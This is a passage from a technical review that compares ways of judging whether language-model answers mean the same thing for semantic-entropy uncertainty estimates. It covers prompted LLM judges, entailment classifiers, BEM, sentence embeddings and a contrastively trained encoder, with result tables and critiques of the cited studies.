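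A prompt can also contain worked examples. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, included them in prompts for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one example, the question is which wife of Henry VIII married four times. Both answers name Anne Boleyn, who is the wrong wife, but the label is still entailment because the judge should compare what the answers claim, whether or not they are true. In another example, "He met a pie-man" does not entail a list of a pie-man, a horse, a cow and a fox. Examples like these let an evaluator specify how to treat extra detail, which is much harder with a ready-made classifier.

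Tjandra and colleagues compared this judge with DeBERTa in an experiment on teaching a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to decline questions it can't answer reliably. They sampled ten answers to each training question and computed the semantic entropy. They then trained the model to say it didn't know when the entropy exceeded a limit, and to give its usual answer otherwise. The judge affected the entropy, and therefore which questions the model learned to decline.

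They scored the result by its distance from a model that answers everything correctly. With *I* wrong answers and *C* correct ones on *N* questions, the distance is

√{[I² + (N − C)²] / (2N²)}

Lower is better. Declining a question that the model would have answered correctly increases the distance, as does a wrong answer. The table gives the averages, with "new datasets" meaning datasets that the researchers had not used to train the model in question:

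| Answers and test questions | Before training | Trained with DeBERTa's entropies | Trained with Llama-3-70B's entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, familiar datasets | 0.380 | 0.411 | 0.364 |
| Sentences, new datasets | 0.425 | 0.432 | 0.406 |
| Short answers, familiar datasets | 0.467 | 0.427 | 0.428 |
| Short answers, new datasets | 0.525 | 0.482 | 0.473 |

With sentence-length answers, training on entropies computed from DeBERTa's judgments made the model slightly worse than before, while training on those from Llama's judgments improved it. With short answers, the two judges gave nearly the same result. This fits DeBERTa's known tendency to treat longer answers that agree as different, which would have taught the model to decline questions it could answer. But the experiment tests the judges only indirectly, since many other steps also affect the result, and Llama-3-8B graded its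 own answers.

#### Replacing one prompted model with another

Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, tested whether an audit would give the same results with a different prompted judge. The audit looks for cases in which a language model takes an unusually uniform position on a sensitive subject. Five models answered 360 prompts six times each. The audit flagged a model's answers to a prompt if they had low semantic entropy and conflicted with the answers of at least 60% of the other models. GPT-4o-mini judged both the clusters and the conflicts. The researchers then replaced it with three open models:

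| Judge | Cases flagged | Reported overlap with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 17 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15 | 88% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 14 | 82% |

The 14-billion-parameter model is a practical replacement for this audit, since an evaluator can download it and keep using the same version. The reported overlap for Llama is probably too high. It is 14 divided by 17, but Min and colleagues also say that Llama flagged some climate cases that GPT-4o-mini had not. If at least one of Llama's 14 cases was new, the overlap was at most 13 of 17, or 76%.

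Two judges could flag the same combinations of model and prompt and still disagree about many pairs of answers, because the audit flagged fewer than 1% of the 1,800 combinations it covered. The smaller judges missed cases mainly because they labelled some pairs neutral that GPT-4o-mini had labelled contradictory. That difference affects the audit's measure of conflict between models, but it doesn't affect two-way clustering, which separates the answers under either label.

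The entropy limit also affects how much the judge's mistakes matter. Six answers in one cluster have an entropy of 0, and separating one of them raises it to 0.45. Min and colleagues counted 14 cases at limits of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 17 at 0.5 and 0.6, because only the higher limits allow one answer to fall outside the cluster. The total of 17 in the judge comparison matches the count at the higher limits, although the main audit used 0.3. The judges might have agreed less at 0.3, where wrongly separating one answer would remove a case from the list.

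#### Cut-offs, wording and cost

When a language-model judge gives a one-word reply, it applies an implicit cut-off, much like picking a classifier's most probable label, and the evaluator can't tell a close decision from an obvious one. The prompt's wording can move this cut-off a long way, as Ilia and Aziz found when they asked their Mistral judge about plausibility instead of entailment.

The program that reads the reply can introduce errors too. Min and colleagues' pseudocode counts a reply as a yes if the word "entailment" appears anywhere in it, so "There is no entailment" would count as a yes. Accepting only an exact one-word reply, and repeating the request otherwise, would prevent this.

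The main objection to prompted judges is the number of calls they need. Sorting six answers takes 10 to 30 calls, so clustering the answers in this audit took between 18,000 and 54,000, minus any that the program could skip by reusing stored replies. The comparisons between models took more calls. An evaluator who runs a small audit once may not mind, but a system that checks every answer before showing it to a user would probably be too slow.

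A larger model also isn't always a better judge. In *Revisiting NLI*, Balamurali and Cheng (2025) collected 3,000 answers from several language models and had people mark whether each matched a reference answer. GPT-4o and a DeBERTa-v3 classifier each agreed with the human marks about 84% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed 56% of the time, and its marks had almost no correlation with the human ones. The paper uses an estimate that GPT-4o runs about 200 billion parameters for each token, several hundred times as many as the classifier has.

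This task was easier for the classifier than clustering because the answer only had to entail the reference, so an answer with extra detail could still pass. The classifier was also trained on 33 datasets, not just MNLI. This may explain why it did well with labels such as "question:" and "answer:" in its input, whereas Pishehvar and colleagues found that a similar template lowered an MNLI classifier's scores.

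Prompted judges have a clearer advantage on program code, where Bouchard and colleagues found that entailment models treated nearly all answers as equivalent and Gemini-2.5-Flash did not. All the prompted judges compared here are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the results probably understate what a prompted judge can now do. Even a judge that understood every answer perfectly would need to be told whether two answers count as equivalent when one gives extra detail.

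### Classifiers trained on answer equivalence

BEM, a classifier that Jannis Bulian and colleagues introduced in 2022, assesses equivalence more directly than an entailment model does. It takes a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and estimates whether the two answers are equivalent. The evaluator can apply a cut-off to this single score, whereas two-way entailment requires two scores.

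In Balamurali and Cheng's comparison, BEM needed the least computation of the stronger judges, and its accuracy was about one percentage point below the entailment classifier's. Accuracy overstates a judge's quality here because most of the answers were correct. The Matthews correlation, which is 0 for a judge whose marks are unrelated to the human ones and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.55 for BEM and 0.65 for the entailment classifier. BEM probably scored lower partly because the human-labelled answers in its training data were shorter than those of current language models.

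The best method in the comparison used logistic regression to combine the entailment score with a check for whether the reference answer appears word for word in the candidate. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.5%. (The abstract gives 89.9%, which doesn't match the results table.) The word check helps with long answers, which the entailment model has trouble with, but it would also find a match for "Paris" in "The capital is not Paris".

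These results concern grading, where one of the two texts is a short, trusted reference, whereas in clustering both texts come from the language model and may be long or wrong. BEM was trained to treat one text as the reference, so its score may change when the two answers swap places. An evaluator who uses it for clustering should therefore score each pair in both orders.

### General sentence embeddings

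Grewal and colleagues replace the entailment model with a general sentence encoder. Their uncertainty score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers, so it reflects degrees of similarity and doesn't require clusters or a cut-off for each pair.

The three pairs that DeBERTa had refused to merge in their examples got high similarities: 0.974 for the answers about mitochondria, 0.927 for mammals and 0.893 for heating ice. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what answers that disagree would score. Hoche and colleagues provide that comparison for another encoder, sentence-t5-large, with their pairs in which only the key fact differs:

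| Pair | Same answer? | General encoder | After special training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "…written by Charles Darwin…" and "…written by Alfred Wallace…" | no | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris" | yes | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The numbers are averages over all pairs of each kind. The general encoder scored the contradictory answers far above the matching ones, so no cut-off would have classified both kinds of pair correctly. A vector for a whole sentence reflects its subject, form and wording, and changing a name alters little of that. The two studies used different encoders, so 0.893 in one isn't directly comparable with 0.91 in the other, but the second result casts doubt on treating a similarity near 0.9 as good evidence of equal meaning.

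Some methods skip the separate encoder and use vectors from inside the language model that wrote the answers. This adds very little computation, but the methods usually take the vector at the last word, which depends heavily on how the answer ends. "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film" name different actors but end identically, and Hoche and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.87 for such pairs.

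General embeddings can still be useful for detecting errors. Hoche and colleagues computed an entropy from the eigenvalues of a sentence-t5-large similarity matrix and got an average AUROC of 0.679, about the same as the kernel methods got with an entailment model. A score averaged over 190 pairs can apparently rank questions reasonably well even when many individual similarities are misleading.

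Grewal and colleagues also found that embeddings outperformed or matched semantic entropy on three datasets of short answers. For NQ-Open, they chose the best uncertainty limit for each method and reported how many answers fell below it:

| Language model | Correct answers accepted, embeddings | Correct answers accepted, semantic entropy | Wrong answers accepted, embeddings | Wrong answers accepted, semantic entropy |
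|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.7% | 65.4% | 26.1% | 16.6% |
| Phi 3.5 | 75.7% | 66.7% | 22.0% | 17.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.5% | 55.7% | 32.9% | 22.6% |

They treat the first two columns as evidence that semantic entropy overestimates uncertainty. But the embedding method also accepted more wrong answers, and any method accepts more correct answers when its limit is more lenient. Subtracting the share of wrong answers accepted from the share of correct ones leaves gains of 3, 4 and 7 percentage points, compared with 9 to 18 points for correct answers alone.

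#### Clustering the vectors

Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal, who cluster vectors computed from the question and answer together, got the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. On SVAMP, the arithmetic dataset, their method did worse than ordinary semantic entropy for Falcon-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-2-7B. This would be expected if two sentences with different numbers have similar vectors.

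A less obvious flaw is that the procedure considers only groupings with at least two clusters, unless the vectors are practically identical. Suppose a model answers "Paris" nine times and "It's Paris" once. The clean-up step removes capital letters and articles but leaves "it's", so the vectors differ slightly, and the method as described has to form two clusters. The frequency-based entropy would then be 0.33, even though all ten answers mean the same. Considering a single cluster first, and keeping it if it passes the compactness check, would fix this.

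### An encoder trained to recognise matching answers

Hoche and colleagues kept the low cost of embeddings but trained the encoder to respond to the fact that answers the question. Labelling thousands of pairs by hand would have been expensive, so they derived the labels from correctness:

1. Llama-3.1-8B answered 3,160 questions from NQ-Open ten times each.
2. A second model, Qwen2.5-32B, compared each answer with the reference and marked it correct or incorrect.
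3. The researchers kept the 1,720 questions that had at least two correct answers and one incorrect answer.
4. For each question, they drew a triplet consisting of two correct answers and an incorrect one. They drew a new triplet every time training returned to the question.

The encoder reads the question together with one answer, averages the vectors of all the tokens, and scales the result to length 1. Training minimises a contrastive loss, which rewards the encoder for placing matching answers closer together than non-matching ones. For a correct answer *a*, another correct answer *p* and an incorrect answer *n*, the loss is

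max(0, sim(a, n) − sim(a, p) + 0.2)

If the two correct answers have a similarity of 0.57 and the wrong answer has a similarity of 0.45 to the first correct answer, the loss is 0.45 − 0.57 + 0.2 = 0.08, and training pushes the two similarities further apart. Once the gap reaches 0.2, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect.

The best version of the method reached an average AUROC of 0.759 when trained with wrong answers to the same question, but only 0.705 with answers to unrelated questions, presumably because the encoder could separate those by topic. Training on matching pairs alone gave 0.650, worse than the untrained encoder's 0.679. The starting encoder mattered much less than the choice of wrong answers, since six different encoders ended up between 0.750 and 0.759.

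The encoder works better when it is given the question as well as the answers, but most of the improvement from training doesn't depend on the question. An encoder trained and tested on the answers alone had an AUROC of 0.742, which is about four fifths of the way from the untrained encoder's score to the score of the encoder trained with the question.

#### What the encoder improved

Hoche and colleagues put the encoder into seven existing uncertainty measures and tested each on 18 combinations of model and dataset. The encoder improved the AUROC in 120 of the 126 cases. Token entropy, one of the seven, uses a single answer and makes no comparisons, and there they used the encoder to give more weight to important words. At least three of the six cases without improvement involved token entropy.

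Comparing 20 answers took about 0.03 seconds per question, compared with about 1.2 seconds for the entailment model. The gain in semantic entropy's AUROC varied widely between datasets:

| Dataset | Type of question | Entailment model | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | text | 0.577 | 0.840 |
| WebQuestions | text | 0.488 | 0.719 |
| HotpotQA | text | 0.674 | 0.725 |
| OK-VQA | about an image | 0.643 | 0.733 |
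| VizWiz | about an image | 0.644 | 0.675 |
| AdVQA | about an image | 0.637 | 0.666 |

The average gain was 0.18 on text questions and 0.05 on image questions. The gains were largest on TriviaQA and WebQuestions, whose factual questions are much like those in the training data. The entailment model also did worst on these two datasets when answer length was unrestricted. The benefit would probably be smaller for short answers or very different kinds of questions. The study didn't compare the encoder with a prompted language model, so it is unclear which would be the better replacement.

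#### Are all correct answers equivalent?

The training method assumes that any two correct answers to a question mean the same. This is a reasonable simplification for "What is the capital of France?" It also trains the encoder to ignore harmless differences in detail, since "1998" and "1 October 1998" can both be correct.

The assumption fails when a question has several right answers. A model asked to name a piece by Beethoven might answer "Für Elise" and "the Moonlight Sonata", both correct. If their similarity is 0.50 and a wrong answer has a similarity of 0.40 to the first, the loss is 0.10, so training pulls two different pieces of music closer together. An encoder that learned to do this well would produce false merges, leaving fewer clusters than there were distinct meanings in the model's answers. It might still have a good AUROC, because merging different correct answers lowers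 the entropy of questions that the model got right.

Hoche and colleagues' tests can't detect this problem, because their matching pairs depend on the same assumption. The questions McCabe and colleagues used would be a good test, since each has several correct answers and a person has already sorted the samples by meaning.

The triplets also never contain two wrong answers, so the encoder gets no direct training on whether two wrong answers agree. If it tended to place wrong answers far apart, it would put paraphrases of the same mistake in different clusters. That would raise the AUROC while making the clusters less accurate. Hoche and colleagues argue that the encoder learns equivalence rather than truth. They point to two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France, which scored 0.980, compared with 0.975 for two sentences naming Paris. This is encouraging, but it is only one pair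 of each kind, and the sentences in each pair differ only in word order. A convincing test would need many paraphrased mistakes, along with pairs of different mistakes, such as "Madrid" and "Lyon".

### Extracting a short answer first

An evaluator can also keep the judge and make its task easier by extracting a short answer from each sample, as Pishehvar and colleagues do. They report an AUROC of 0.871 on school mathematics problems with extracted answers but give no result without extraction, so the effect of extraction is unknown.

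When answers are numbers, a program can extract them and check whether they are equal, which makes an entailment model almost unnecessary. Pishehvar and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is closer to self-consistency, an older method that counts how often each final answer occurs, than to full semantic entropy. A rule that takes the last number as the answer needs complete outputs. If a length limit cuts off a solution, the program will extract an intermediate result instead. Pishehvar and colleagues raised their limit from 128 to 256 tokens to leave room for the reasoning.

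A prompted language model can extract the short answer from ordinary prose. This takes ten calls for ten answers, compared with up to 90 if the same model judges every pair in both directions. The model may extract the wrong phrase, and an answer such as "either Sydney or Canberra" has no single short form.

The trained encoder does something similar without a separate step. Because it averages the token vectors, tokens with longer vectors influence the result more. Hoche and colleagues examined 232 correct answers to TriviaQA questions, each containing an accepted reference answer word for word. The most influential token was part of the reference answer 72% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a token chosen at random. Nobody had marked where the answer was during training, so the encoder must have learned to emphasise it from the triplets.

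If an evaluator combines extraction with an entailment model, the extraction has to work on every sample. If the extraction shortens nine answers to "Canberra" but leaves the tenth as a full sentence, the entailment model still has to compare a bare name with a sentence, which is one of the comparisons it handles worst.
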